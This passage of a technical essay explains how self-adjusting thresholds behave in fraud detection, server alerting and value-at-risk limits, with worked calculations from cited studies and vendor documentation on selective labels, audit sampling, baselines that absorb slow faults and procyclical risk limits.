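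Another reply is that human control was often nominal under manual configuration too, as the records from Google and from intensive care suggest. A shop that has left its cut-off at 80 for three years has little knowledge to lose by delegating it, and this is probably true of most merchants. The pessimistic argument is still important, but it applies more narrowly to organisations whose experts learned from tuning their systems by hand, like the Google teams that wrote their own scaling rules.

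### Where the four views disagree

The four views lead to different expectations about how self-tuning systems behave in practice. They part on six questions:

- Can a system find the right values when its own decisions determine which outcomes it sees? People who rely on the objective need the answer to be yes.
- Does a baseline that learns from recent data come to accept a slow fault as normal? If it does, people who chose only a sensitivity level may never hear of the fault.
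- Can risk limits that work well for each firm make a crisis worse when they all tighten at once? Approving each firm's model separately would not prevent that.
- Does the choice of objective settle what a system will do, or can software pursue the objective in ways that nobody chose?
- What stays fixed when an agent can rewrite its own instructions and tools? Fixed limits and change plans both depend on something that the agent cannot alter.
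- Can anyone establish afterwards which threshold was in force, and why? Sceptics doubt it, and the other three views need it to be possible if people are to answer for what their systems did.

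## Can a fraud system learn from outcomes that its own decisions shape?

When its cut-off was 80, the online shop approved payments that scored between 66 and 80 and found out which were fraudulent, so its software could work out how a cut-off of 66 would have performed. With the cut-off at 66, the shop blocks those payments and no longer finds out which are fraudulent. If the thieves move on, the software has no recent record to show that 80 would be safe again. It can estimate the effect of tightening much better than the effect of loosening, and people who rely on the objective to control the software need both estimates.

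### From the score to the chargeback

*Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce*, by Tax, de Vries and colleagues at the travel site Booking.com (2021), describes what happens after a customer clicks "buy". A model scores the payment, and a decision system combines the score with rules investigators wrote. The system then approves the payment, asks the customer for more verification, blocks it or sends it to an investigator. To learn from the case, the model needs a label, a record of whether the payment was fraudulent. Labels come from investigators or from outside, for example when a card issuer reports fraud.

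Outside reports are slow because a cardholder has to notice the payment on a statement and dispute it, after which the shop has to return the money (a chargeback). This can take two months, Manapat explained in *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, a 2018 talk about Stripe's fraud models. Stripe therefore left out roughly the last 60 days of payments when it built a model, so a model that went live on 31 December was not trained on payments from November or December.

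| Decision | What the shop learns | When |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | Whether the cardholder disputes the payment | Up to about two months later |
| Send to an investigator | What the investigator concludes | Usually much sooner |
| Block | Usually nothing | Never |

### Learning from old and new outcomes together

Concept drift makes this delay harmful. Customers change their habits when they travel or shop for holidays. A merchant's sale attracts buyers unlike its regular customers. Fraudsters find out which payments get through and imitate them. Tax and colleagues call this last kind adversarial drift. It is partly a response to the system's own decisions, because a threshold that stops one method of fraud encourages fraudsters to find another, which may require a different threshold.

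The shop can learn from old payments with nearly complete labels or from recent ones with very few. Carcillo, Le Borgne and colleagues (2018), in *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection*, use both, with a method that their research group had developed earlier. They worked with the payments company Worldline on 12 million card transactions, of which about 0.2% were fraudulent. The system raises 100 alerts a day, and investigators contact the cardholders to find out whether the transactions were genuine. One classifier learns from these recent alerts, and a second learns from transactions old enough for their outcomes to be treated as known. The final estimate is a weighted average:

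P(fraud) = w × P(delayed labels) + (1 − w) × P(recent feedback)

Suppose thieves start using a new method. The classifier trained on delayed labels has no examples of it and estimates a 10% risk, while the classifier trained on recent feedback estimates 70%. If w is 0.5, the combined estimate is 40%. If a single classifier learned from all the data at once, a few thousand recent alerts would probably have little effect among millions of older transactions.

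The recent feedback is skewed, though, because investigators check only the transactions that look riskiest. A new kind of fraud with low scores would not produce an alert. Carcillo and colleagues therefore consider using some of the 100 daily alerts for exploration, and cite earlier work in which random checks were better at finding changes far from the cases a model usually selects for checking. But they say that choosing all alerts at random would be impractical in a working system. With fraud at 0.2%, 100 random checks a day would find about one fraud every five days.

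They also consider picking unchecked transactions at random and labelling them genuine, which takes less work than checking them. Only about 2 in 1,000 of these labels would be wrong. The method relies on fraud being rare, so it would fail for blocked payments, where fraud is much more common.

### Detecting change before the labels arrive

Software can also look for drift without waiting for labels. *Automatic Model Monitoring for Data Streams* (Pinto, Sampaio and Bizarro, 2019) describes SAMM, an early system from the fraud-detection company Feedzai. SAMM compares the distribution of fraud scores over about half a day with the distribution over the three days before. It raises an alarm if the difference is larger than 95% of those it has measured so far, so the monitor tunes its own threshold too.

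Pinto and colleagues tested SAMM on more than 22 million online transactions from two companies. Data scientists rated 100 reports, 52 from alarms and 48 from quiet periods. They were more confident that something had really happened when a report came from an alarm, but they did not see significantly clearer patterns in those reports. For one company, even the difference in confidence was not significant until the data scientists had seen an extra chart. The researchers had lowered that company's alarm threshold to the 85th percentile because they expected more unusual events, and they suspect this produced false alarms.

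Even a true alarm doesn't show whether to loosen or tighten the cut-off. Pinto and colleagues point out that a popular sale and a fraud attack can both shift the scores. The shop may want to loosen its cut-off during a sale, to avoid turning away honest buyers, but tighten it during an attack.

*Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (Tan, Shih and colleagues, all at American Express, 2025) compares the features of the data instead of the scores. The method divides the training data, a reference set and the new data into batches. It measures each training batch's distance from a reference batch and from a batch of new data, then tests whether the two distances differ on average. In simulations without drift, the versions of this test gave false alarms 3% to 6% of the time.

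The amount of drift the test missed depended on the distance measure. With one measure, it missed only 1% of the largest shifts in the features' averages, and with another it missed 91%. But with the second measure, it caught every case of the largest change in correlations between features, while a standard test that looks at one feature at a time missed 99% of these cases. The choice of drift detector therefore affects which changes an engineer will miss. All these results come from artificial data.

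No test of this kind can detect every change that matters. If x stands for what the model observes about a payment and y for whether it is fraudulent, then

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x)

Without labels, only P(x), the distribution of payment features, is visible. Suppose 1,000 payments a month come from new devices late at night, and 10 of them are fraudulent. If the next month has 1,000 payments that look the same but 50 are fraudulent, neither the features nor the scores will have changed. Thieves who successfully imitate honest customers cause this kind of drift.

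### When retraining is the wrong response

Even real drift may not require immediate retraining, because the new labels may not have arrived or the model may still be accurate enough. A fault in the data can also look like drift. If a supplier's error leaves the billing country blank on every payment, a model retrained that week may learn to ignore that field, and will then do worse once the supplier fixes the error.

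Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026), in *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, designed a policy for such cases. The system retrains its model only if a drift detector has fired, at least 70% of the labels in the training window have arrived, and accuracy has fallen by a set amount. Otherwise it alerts a person and keeps the old model. A retrained model handles 20% of cases at first and then all of them, while the old model is kept as a backup. The system returns to the old model if the new one does worse or the incoming data look corrupted.

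They compared this policy with simpler ones on 13 streams of data, such as electricity prices, weather and flight delays, and counted each retraining as equal to a number of wrong predictions. Contrary to their expectations, their policy did not always do best. When a retraining counted as one wrong prediction, the best policy on every stream was to retrain either on a schedule or whenever the detector fired. The three-way policy beat all three of scheduled retraining, detector-triggered retraining and no retraining on only four streams, and only when the number of wrong predictions assigned to a retraining was within a certain range. On all four streams, that range included values from about 240 to 960.

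The policy did avoid many premature retrainings. On one stream, it retrained twice per run before the inserted drift, compared with 17 times for the detector-triggered policy. But it still did worse overall on that stream when retraining required few resources. Switching off the trial stage improved results on 11 of the 13 streams, because the trials rejected many new models that would have helped. On subtly corrupted data, where going back to the old model should have been most useful, the policy did worse than both retraining policies in all 30 runs.

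For a fraud team, the choice probably depends on the cost of retraining, including the cost of checking the new model. If a wrong decision costs $10 on average, a fully automatic retraining that costs $50 is worth doing often, as Dasari's simulations also suggest. A retraining that takes $5,000 of staff time costs as much as 500 errors, so the extra conditions may be worth using. The comparison is rough because none of the 13 streams involved fraud and all errors counted equally. Every label in those streams also arrived eventually, whereas a fraud model gets no labels for the payments it blocks, even if it retrains every night.

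### How blocking hides its own mistakes

Manapat illustrated the effect with a team that builds a fraud model at the end of 2013 and starts to block every payment with a score above 50. A year later, the team builds a new model in the same way, from the same months of the year, and it performs much worse. Manapat attributed the decline to the first model's blocking rather than to fraudsters adapting. The new model was trained on a year of payments from which the first had already removed most of the obvious fraud.

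Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because earlier decisions determine which cases have labels. It also affects the threshold. Suppose the shop lowers its cut-off from 66 to 58, and 200 payments a week fall between the two, 6 of them fraudulent. Once enough time has passed for chargebacks to arrive, the shop's figures will show 6 fewer missed frauds a week. They won't show the 194 honest customers it turned away, although a few may complain. The software can therefore use chargebacks to correct a cut-off that is too high, but it has little evidence when a cut-off is too low, because it doesn't see how the blocked payments would have turned out.

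The shop's change plan has the same weakness. It allowed a new version only if it blocked no more than 2% of the honest payments in a test set. If the test set contains only payments that the old version approved, it leaves out the honest payments that looked suspicious, which are the ones the new version is most likely to block. The new version could then pass the test and still block far more than 2% of all honest payments.

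The software could loosen the cut-off for a week and count the extra chargebacks. But that week might be unusual for reasons unrelated to the cut-off, and the shop would have to accept every payment in the wider range.

### Releasing a few blocked payments at random

An audit sample gives the shop the missing evidence at a lower cost. Suppose the shop blocks 10,000 payments in a month. It picks 1% of them at random, lets those 100 go through and waits for the chargebacks. If 20 prove fraudulent, the estimate for all the blocked payments is

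20 / 0.01 = 2,000 frauds

About 8,000 of the 10,000 blocked payments were therefore honest. Because the sample had only 100 payments, the true number of frauds could plausibly be from about 1,300 to 2,900, but even with 2,900 frauds, most of the blocks were wrong.

That does not necessarily make the cut-off too low. With the costs used earlier, 5 for a false block and 95 for a missed fraud, the shop should block any payment with a fraud risk above 5%, and the risk here averages 20%. The average may conceal a group of payments that the shop should approve, however. Suppose the sample divides like this:

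| Score of the released payments | Released | Fraudulent | Cost of the fraud | Saved by not blocking honest customers | Net cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just above the cut-off | 60 | 2 | 190 | 290 | −100 |
| Well above the cut-off | 40 | 18 | 1,710 | 110 | 1,600 |
| All | 100 | 20 | 1,900 | 400 | 1,500 |

The audit costs the shop 1,500 overall. Releasing the high-scoring payments loses more than that, but releasing the others recovers part of the loss. Just above the cut-off, only 2 of the 60 released payments (3.3%) were fraudulent. If that rate is right for the 6,000 payments this group represents, the shop should raise its cut-off and approve them, which would save about 10,000 a month. But a sample of 60 is weak evidence, and if the true rate is 8%, approving those payments would lose about 18,000 a month. To be reasonably sure that the rate is below 5%, the shop would need to release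 roughly 500 payments from that group.

Releasing payments near the right cut-off should cost little, because approving a payment there costs about the same as blocking it. Manapat recommended concentrating the sample there because the model is least certain near the cut-off. Stripe's method gives each blocked payment a chance of release that falls as its score rises, perhaps to 1 in 10,000 at a score of 100. Each released payment is then weighted by 1 divided by its chance of release, so one released with a probability of 0.05 counts as twenty payments. The team uses the same weights to train the next model on these payments. It can also use the sample to test any number of cut-offs and new models without running a separate trial for each.

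However, very small chances of release make the estimates unstable, because a payment released with a probability of 1 in 10,000 counts as 10,000 payments. When Stripe first plotted its model's performance over a moving 90-day window, the figures jumped whenever such a payment entered or left the window. The calculation also assumes that cases are independent, but a thief may try the same card ten times in a row. Manapat therefore advised releasing or blocking a customer's whole checkout session rather than single payments.

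Investigators could instead contact the holders of the sampled cards before releasing any payments, which would avoid most of the fraud. But checking 100 blocked payments would take as much work as a full day's alerts in the system that Carcillo and colleagues studied.

### How old the evidence can be

By the time the chargebacks arrive, the audit describes payments from weeks ago. Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, proposes a rule for deciding whether such evidence is still good enough. The system approves low scores automatically, blocks high ones and sends the rest to an analyst. It may act without an analyst in a given range of scores only if

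U + L × age ≤ limit

U is a cautious upper estimate of the error rate from the audit. The age is the average age of the audited cases, and L is the most the error rate could have risen per day since those cases. Payments in any range that fails the test go to analysts.

One of Deng's examples uses a public set of online card payments. Among 6,643 audited payments with low scores, 85 were fraudulent, or about 1.3%, and the upper estimate of the fraud rate was 1.906%. The limit was 2%, so the system could approve such payments automatically if the fraud rate had stayed the same. But the audited payments were 15.21 days old on average. If the fraud rate could have risen by 0.01 percentage points a day, the upper estimate would be 1.906 + 0.152 = 2.058%, which is above the limit, and the system could not approve these payments automatically.

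Small changes in L therefore have a large effect on how many payments the system can handle automatically. On this dataset, the share was 84.4% if Deng assumed no change in the fraud rate, 53% if the rate could rise by 0.02 points a day, and 5.4% if it could rise by 0.05 points. Slow labels also reduced the automated share. On a set of Bitcoin transactions, it fell from 75.3% to 42.4% when labels were delayed by seven time steps.

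Audits also take up the time of the analysts whose work automation is supposed to reduce. For the online card payments, with labels arriving after three days, Deng found these totals:

| Share of payments audited | Share of payments that people review, audits included |
|---|---|
| 5% | 27.0% |
| 10% | 23.2% |
| 20% | 29.5% |
| 30% | 37.6% |

With few audits, there is too little evidence to justify much automation, so more payments go to analysts. Analysts also lose time when there are many audits, because they check payments that the system could have handled alone. The lowest point was at 20% in two other datasets when labels arrived at once.

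Automatic blocking was much harder to justify than automatic approval. Deng required that no more than 5% of automatic blocks fall on honest payments, and neither card dataset ever gave enough evidence that blocking would meet this limit. The limit is much stricter than the one implied by the shop's costs of 5 and 95, which would allow almost 95% of a group of blocks to be wrong.

Somebody also has to choose L, because it cannot be determined from the data alone. Deng proves this by describing two worlds with identical evidence so far, where the payments that the system now approves are all honest in one and all fraudulent in the other. Without some assumption about how fast things can change, no amount of past evidence rules out the second world. Deng tried to estimate L from past audits, but the results were 8 to 16 times the risk limit, too large to use. In simulations, the system approved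 unsafe automation in up to 61% of cases when L was set at half its true value, against about 4% when L was correct. Deng also simulated the audits and delays, so the figures show how the method behaves under its assumptions rather than what a payment company would save.

### Who decides to pay for the audit

These results suggest that software can find a good cut-off by itself if it has an audit sample and a defensible assumption about how fast fraud changes. People can then set the objective and leave the threshold to the software, but someone has to agree to let some fraud through to collect the audit sample. Manapat gave the example of a risk team that allows $10,000 of such losses a month.

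Stripe's *How we built it*, an engineer's account from 2023, says that the company's fraud system assesses more than 1,000 characteristics of each payment in under 100 milliseconds. Roughly 1 in 1,000 payments is fraudulent, and the system wrongly blocks 0.1% of legitimate ones. If both figures apply to the same payments, a million payments include about 1,000 frauds and 999 false blocks. About half the system's blocks would be wrong even if it caught every fraud, and the share would be higher if it missed any.

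Stripe's engineers study past attacks in detail, look for signals such as throwaway email addresses, and meet every week to discuss new fraud trends, including findings from the dark web. They do not spend their time choosing cut-offs. A change in the model's design cut its training time by more than 85%, to under two hours, so the engineers can try several ideas in a day.

In May 2026, Stripe announced fraud models customised for individual businesses, and said that for early users they detect at least 15% more fraud with no increase in false positives. To check the claim about false positives, a business would need to know how many of the blocked payments were legitimate. Stripe also advises companies that issue cards to choose blocking thresholds by testing them on their own past data. This works well the first time, when the company has not yet blocked anything based on the score. A year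 later, the past data will lack the payments that the first threshold blocked, unless the company has released some of them at random.

Software could also choose the size of the audit. Tax and colleagues list multi-armed bandits, which are methods for balancing immediate returns against learning that improves later decisions, as one possible solution to the selective labels problem. But software that minimises only this month's losses would never release a payment with a high score, since each release is expected to lose money. It would release some only if its objective gave some value to better decisions later, and someone has to decide how much value to give them.

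The processor decides whether to release a suspicious payment, but if the payment proves fraudulent, the merchant pays the chargeback unless the processor refunds it. Every merchant that uses the model benefits from what it learns. A merchant who chose the "maximise protection" setting would probably be surprised to find that the processor had deliberately let through some payments the model had flagged.

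## Does an alert baseline learned from recent data come to accept a fault?

Engineers rarely have a minute-by-minute record of whether a server was healthy, so their monitoring software usually learns a baseline from the server's recent behaviour and raises an alert when a measurement departs from it. When a fault develops slowly, the software learns the baseline partly from faulty behaviour.

### Rules that nobody has time to revise

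Engineers at the internet company in the AlertGuardian study wrote its more than 200,000 alert rules by hand, including 59,607 for a single system. The rules often used fixed thresholds, and the company usually treated them as valid indefinitely. Over 70% of its more than 200 systems averaged at least 200 alerts a minute, and some produced tens of thousands a day without a single failure. In *Characterizing and Mitigating Anti-patterns of Alerts in Industrial Cloud Systems* (2022), Yang, Shen and colleagues examined over four million alerts at Huawei Cloud and also found outdated rules among the causes of unhelpful alerts.

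AlertGuardian revises rules in several steps. A small model separates the alerts that look like constant background noise from those that may matter. Every 30 minutes, language models examine the rules behind the noise, look up the company's documents on them and propose changes, such as raising a processor threshold from 40% to 60%. Another step replays past alerts under the new rule. A proposal passes only if it keeps every critical alert and leaves less than 5% noise, and the software gives up on a rule after 30 failed attempts. The company's engineers then accept or reject what has passed. Adding up the figures that Yu and colleagues report for four systems gives these totals:

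| Kind of change | Proposed | Accepted | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge duplicate rules | 194 | 158 | 81% |
| Combine similar rules | 385 | 111 | 29% |
| Move a threshold | 310 | 76 | 25% |
| Add a time condition | 285 | 30 | 11% |

In a pilot on a gaming platform, the roughly 100 accepted changes removed more than 50,000 false alarms a day. But the engineers rejected three-quarters of the new thresholds, even though these had passed the replay. Yu and colleagues say that a moved threshold can overgeneralise from past data. They do not report how many of the rejected thresholds would have hidden a fault.

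### Three ways to calculate a threshold

Software that sets thresholds without asking an engineer most simply uses a rolling average:

threshold = mean of recent readings + k × their standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely the readings spread around their mean. If processor use over the past week averaged 50% with a standard deviation of 4, and k is 3, the threshold is 62%. Splunk's *What Is Adaptive Thresholding?* warns that one bad day can distort the threshold. Six hourly readings of 100% during an outage would raise it to about 82% for the following week.

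A seasonal baseline repeats the calculation for different times of the day or week, since a surge to 600 requests a minute may be alarming at 3 a.m. but ordinary at noon. Splunk offers this method in its monitoring software, IT Service Intelligence (ITSI). According to Splunk's *Create adaptive KPI thresholds in ITSI*, the software sorts the last seven days of readings into time blocks every midnight and calculates new thresholds for each block. (A KPI, or key performance indicator, is any measurement that the software monitors.) Users can exclude outliers from the calculation, but they then have to set another threshold to define an outlier.

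*Anomaly Detection in Streams with Extreme Value Theory* (Siffer, Fouque and colleagues, 2017) describes a third method, SPOT, which uses extreme value theory to estimate the threshold from the highest readings alone. The statisticians Fisher and Tippett in 1928, and the mathematician Gnedenko in 1943, showed that the most extreme values follow similar patterns for almost any distribution of the ordinary values. After North Sea waves overwhelmed Dutch dikes in 1953 and killed more than 1,800 people, statisticians used such methods to calculate how high a dike must be for waves to top it only very rarely.

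SPOT starts from a high level t, usually one that 98% of readings stay below, and fits a curve to the amounts by which the other readings exceed it. The alert threshold is

z = t + (σ / γ) × ((q × n / N)^(−γ) − 1)

Here n is the number of readings so far and N is the number above t. The fitted numbers σ and γ describe how large the excesses are and how often very large ones occur. The risk q is the chance that a normal reading will exceed z. Suppose 200 of 10,000 response times were above 100 milliseconds, σ is 10, γ is 0.1 and q is 0.0001. Then

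q × n / N = 0.0001 × 10,000 / 200 = 0.005

0.005^(−0.1) ≈ 1.70

z ≈ 100 + 100 × 0.70 = 170

With one reading a minute, 10,000 readings take about a week, so the engineer should expect one false alarm a week. Raising q to 0.001 would lower the threshold to about 135 and produce ten false alarms a week.

Apart from a few technical settings, a person now chooses only q, which sets the rate of false alarms. In a test on a 15-minute recording of network traffic, the method caught 86% of the malicious traffic with less than 4% false positives when q was 0.0001. An engineer who picks q doesn't specify how bad a missed fault would be, whereas the shop in Elkan's calculation stated what both kinds of mistake cost.

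### Why a steady rise goes unnoticed

The rolling average has a weakness that follows from its formula. Suppose a measurement rises by b with every reading, and the software compares the newest reading with the last w readings, including itself. The mean of those readings is the level from about half a window ago, so

distance from the mean = b × (w − 1) / 2

standard deviation = b × √((w² − 1) / 12)

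Dividing the first by the second cancels b:

distance / standard deviation = √3 × √((w − 1) / (w + 1))

The ratio of the distance to the standard deviation is always below √3, or about 1.73. A steeper rise increases both in the same proportion, so once a steady rise fills the window, an alert set at three standard deviations does not trigger, whatever the slope. Noise in the readings increases the standard deviation and lowers the ratio further.

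Recalculating the baseline once a day changes little. With a seven-day window updated every midnight, the ratio reaches about 2.2 by the end of the next day. If the software compares each hour with the same hour on the previous seven days, the ratio is 2.

A slow memory leak shows the effect. Suppose a program fails to release memory it has finished with, so memory use on its server starts at 60% and rises by one percentage point a day. The readings have random noise with a standard deviation of 2 points, the window is a week and k is 3.

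| Day | Memory in use | Mean of the past week | Standard deviation | Alert threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% | 2.0 | 66% |
| 7 | 67% | 63.5% | 2.8 | 72% |
| 21 | 81% | 77.5% | 2.8 | 86% |
| 35 | 95% | 91.5% | 2.8 | 100% |
| 40 | 100% | 96.5% | 2.8 | 105% |

After the first week, the threshold stays about five points above the actual level. Noise occasionally pushes a single reading over it, somewhat more often than in a healthy week, but many alerts require several high readings in a row. On day 35 the threshold reaches 100%, which no reading can exceed, and five days later the server runs out of memory.

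The alert is most likely to fire when the rise begins, while most of the window still consists of flat readings. For the trend alone to cross three standard deviations, the measurement must rise by about 27 times the standard deviation of the noise per window. On this server that would be about 55 points a week, fast enough to fill the memory in five days. Noise would help somewhat slower rises trigger the alert, and a rise that accelerates sharply may also trigger it later.

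Lowering k to 1.7 would catch steep rises. But if the noise follows a bell curve, it would also flag over 4% of healthy readings, or about 60 a day at one reading a minute.

SPOT is only partly protected. It never learns from a reading that triggers an alert, so a sudden fault cannot raise the alert threshold, z. But readings between t and z do move z. DSPOT, a version for drifting data, measures the difference between each reading and a moving average of recent normal readings. A steady rise adds a constant amount to each difference, and DSPOT misses the rise if that amount is small compared with z. Someone could therefore hide harmful activity from such a baseline by increasing that activity slowly.

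Splunk gives an example of this problem in its advice to customers. Processor use creeps from 60% to 70%, 80% and then 90% while the threshold keeps adjusting, until 95% counts as normal. The problem follows from the feature's purpose, because Splunk says nightly recalculation ensures that "gradual changes in behavior don't trigger false alerts". The software cannot distinguish a gradual fault from gradual growth in the number of customers.

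Splunk's figures are an illustration, not data from an incident. Amazon Web Services had a real leak in October 2012, when some storage servers kept trying to contact a failed data-collection server and slowly used up their memory. AWS monitored total memory use on each server, but no alarm caught the leak. Memory use on these servers varied widely in normal operation, which would make a slow rise harder to detect with any method. The incident shows that slow leaks can escape monitoring. It does not show that a moving baseline was to blame, because AWS's account does not describe the alarm as self-adjusting, so the case against moving baselines rests mainly on the arithmetic.

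### A reference that does not move

The engineer could compare new readings with a fixed set of readings from a healthy period. If the software had kept the first week's threshold of 66%, memory use would have crossed it after six days. *Causal Anomaly Detection for Lithium-Ion Battery Degradation* (2026) uses this approach, comparing each battery's current behaviour with data from when it entered service.

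A battery's healthy state stays useful as a standard for years, but a web service's normal behavior changes for good reasons. If a popular new feature raises normal memory use to 70%, the alert will go off every day until someone chooses a new reference period. Similarly, DSPOT's moving average stops updating during an alert, so a harmless but lasting jump in traffic could keep the alert on until someone resets it.

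The battery method also offers a compromise, a rolling baseline that leaves out the most recent readings so that a lasting anomaly doesn't affect it immediately. In the memory example, leaving out the last five days would produce an alert within about a week. A harmless jump would also set off the alert, but only until the new readings entered the baseline. A much longer window of 90 days would also produce an alert for the leak after about a week, but the baseline would take three months to adjust fully to a legitimate change.

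Splunk's *Monitor KPI data drift in ITSI* describes a separate detector for slow changes, which needs at least three months of data or a clear historical pattern. A person sets the drift tolerance, the percentage by which a measurement may depart from its baseline. With a tolerance of 20%, memory use that began at 60% would trigger the detector when it passed 72%, on day 12 of the leak. Correcting for the threshold that software sets therefore still requires a person to set one. The retailer Target also monitors slow and sudden changes separately, in a system that uses a language model to judge product recommendations and search results. Nesen, Reddy and colleagues (2026) point out in *MOSS* that such a change may come from the recommendation software or from the language model that judges it.

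Even a fixed reference misses drift that stays small compared with the noise. Hong (2026), in *The Boiling Frog Threshold*, gradually corrupted the sensor readings of four simulated robots and used detectors that compared a model's prediction errors with those from before the corruption began. The detectors almost never fired below a certain rate of drift and nearly always fired above it. A larger prediction model did not lower that rate. The runs ended 700 steps after the drift began, so the detectors might have caught some of the slower drifts later. But a one-legged robot often fell over before the drift was detected. At one rate of drift, it fell after an average of 25 steps, while a detector needed about 50 steps of data.

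Engineers can also search directly for a rising trend. The method in *Online Memory Leak Detection in the Cloud-based Infrastructures* (2021) treats a steady climb as normal if the historical data contain the same climb, unless memory use exceeds its earlier maximum. This avoids false alarms about machines that always behave this way, but a leak that was already under way when the history began could pass as normal for a while. In *Memory Leak Detection Algorithms in the Cloud-based Infrastructure* (2021), three algorithms made the opposite mistake, reporting a leak on a machine whose memory use was rising steadily for other reasons. Only a version with an extra filter avoided the error.

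### A limit based on what users experience

A service-level objective is a target for how well a service should work for its users, such as 99.9% of requests over 30 days succeeding within 300 milliseconds. At a million requests a day, that allows 1,000 slow or failed requests a day, or 30,000 over the period. If the leak eventually slows 2% of requests, 20,000 a day miss the target, and the 30-day allowance is gone in a day and a half. An alert based on the objective would still go off if the memory readings looked normal, because the software does not learn the 99.9% from its own data. The objective is outside the part of the system that adjusts itself, like the maximum level that a runtime filter enforces, but an alert can only report a breach, not prevent it.

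Google's Autopilot software sets memory limits automatically, but the company has been warier of learned alerts. Its engineers write in *Monitoring Distributed Systems* that they avoid "magic" systems that try to learn thresholds, except for simple rules that detect unexpected changes in how many requests users send.

An alert based on a service-level objective may come late. A leak often has little effect on users until memory is nearly full, so the alert might sound a day or two before the server fails, or after it has begun to fail. A fixed ceiling of 90% on memory use would give ten days' notice in the example. But someone has to choose that ceiling, and fixed thresholds like it caused many of the false alarms that led Yu and colleagues to build AlertGuardian. On servers like those at AWS, where memory use normally swings widely, a 90% ceiling might trigger alerts constantly.

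A company needs such ceilings only for what users notice, such as errors and delays, and for resources that can run out, such as memory and disk space. Self-adjusting thresholds can cover the rest of the 59,607 rules with less risk, because a slow fault they miss should eventually show up in one of the measures with a fixed ceiling.

### Asking a person before the baseline moves far

The software could also adjust thresholds freely within a range and ask an engineer before going outside it. As with updates to the shop's fraud model, the rule has to compare each new threshold with the last one a person approved. In the memory example, no nightly change is larger than about 2%, so a rule requiring approval for nightly changes above 10% would never apply. A rule requiring approval once the threshold was 10% above the approved 66% would make the software stop and ask on day 8, with memory use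 at about 68%.

The engineer then has to decide whether the shift is a fault. Splunk recommends reviewing its proposed thresholds before applying them, using a chart that shows when the current and proposed thresholds would have raised alerts in the past. It considers few alerts during normal operation a good sign. On day 21 of the leak, the chart would show no alerts for a proposed threshold of 86%, which could mislead an engineer who believes the server has been healthy. The chart is useful only if the engineer has some other way of knowing which periods were normal.

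An engineer can also easily accept the fault by mistake. When Splunk's software detects drift, its configuration screen offers a button that generates new recommended thresholds for the affected measurement. Accepting them before looking for the cause fits the thresholds to the leak.

Limited reviewer time also constrains this remedy. If 1% of the rules in the 59,607-rule system reached their limits in a week, engineers would have about 600 shifts to investigate. Teams under this pressure tend to reduce the number of alerts. Target uses a version of its monitor that caught 58% of the bad recommendations in a test set, even though another version caught 75%. One of several reasons Nesen and colleagues give for this choice is that it kept the number of alerts manageable for human reviewers.

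### Software that chooses the settings

A self-adjusting threshold still has settings of its own. Splunk's users originally had to divide the week into time blocks, choose a statistical method and decide how far a reading could depart from normal. Rajyaguru reports in *ML-Powered Assistance for Adaptive Thresholding in ITSI* that this could take several hours or more for a single measurement. In 2023 Splunk therefore introduced software that recommends these settings.

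The software divides the past readings into days and groups the days that look alike, such as working days and days off. If the groups are not distinct enough, it makes no recommendation. Otherwise it removes the readings that look anomalous and sets the multiplier k to the largest departure among those that remain, so no reading it counted as normal would have raised an alert. Rajyaguru reports that the developers checked the method against six sample series for which they already had the expected settings. The software reproduced the expected time blocks exactly, but six series is a small sample for a tool that customers apply to thousands of measurements.

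Splunk has since handed over more of the work:

| Kind of threshold | What the software sets | What a person sets |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | Nothing | The threshold |
| Adaptive | The threshold, every night | Time blocks, method and multiplier |
| Adaptive, with recommendations | The threshold, and proposals for the other settings | Period of data to analyse and sensitivity, then approval |
| Adaptive, with "dynamic recalibration" | The threshold, and continuing updates to the time blocks | Period of data to analyse and sensitivity |

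Splunk's *Configure entity thresholds in ITSI* describes dynamic recalibration as an optional job that keeps the time blocks in line with the latest data. Another option sets up time blocks automatically for any new machine that joins a service. According to the same page for a more recent version of the product, the software can also select a fixed or an adaptive threshold for each machine, and set whether high readings, low readings or both raise an alert.

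The engineer who sets the sensitivity can preview the recommended thresholds for up to ten machines before saving them. In a service with 500 machines, nobody has seen the thresholds for at least 490 of them when the calculation starts. The engineer can look them up afterwards, one machine at a time. If one of these machines was already leaking memory throughout the period the software analysed, its first threshold will be calculated from data that includes the leak.

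## Do risk limits that adjust themselves make a market crisis worse?

In a financial market, one firm's risk limit can affect other firms, whereas an alert threshold that drifts on one company's servers doesn't affect any other company's servers. When the limit tightens, it can force the firm to sell, and the sale moves the price that other firms use to calculate their own limits. A rule that is sensible for each firm may therefore do harm when many firms follow it.

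### A limit that tightens by itself

Banks and funds often limit their risk by value-at-risk (VaR), the loss a portfolio should exceed only with a stated small probability over a stated period. If daily returns follow a bell curve, a loss will be larger than 2.33 standard deviations on about one day in a hundred, so

99% one-day VaR = 2.33 × daily volatility × position

where volatility is the standard deviation of daily returns. With a volatility of 1%, the VaR is 2.33% of the position. If a manager sets a VaR limit of 10 million, the trader can hold 10 / 0.0233, or about 429 million.

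Software re-estimates the volatility every day. A well-known method comes from RiskMetrics, a system that the bank J.P. Morgan published in the 1990s:

new variance = 0.94 × old variance + 0.06 × (today's return)²

Variance is volatility squared. The number 0.94, called lambda, determines how slowly the software forgets old returns. Suppose the price falls by 5% in a day. In percentage points,

0.94 × 1² + 0.06 × 5² = 2.44

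√2.44 ≈ 1.56

With a volatility of 1.56%, the VaR is about 3.64% of the position, so the trader can hold only 275 million. That is 36% less than the day before, although the manager's limit is still 10 million. The fall has already cut the position to 408 million, so the trader has to sell 133 million.

The cut is deepest when the market was calm beforehand:

| Volatility before the fall | Largest position before | Largest position after a 5% fall | Reduction |
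|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 858 million | 326 million | 62% |
| 1% | 429 million | 275 million | 36% |
| 2% | 215 million | 187 million | 13% |

The limit is procyclical: it loosens in good times and tightens in bad ones. Months of quiet trading let the trader build a very large position, and one bad day then forces the trader to sell most of it. If ordinary 1% days follow the fall, half of the extra variance disappears within about 11 trading days, and the trader can start to buy again.

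A 5% rise has the same effect on the estimate as a 5% fall, because the formula squares the return. A trader who has bet on a falling price would then have to buy, which would push the price up further.

### When many firms sell at once

Suppose 20 firms each hold 429 million of the same asset under the same rule, and each billion they sell in a day lowers the price by 3%. Some outside news causes the first 5% fall. The firms then sell the next day to get back within their limits:

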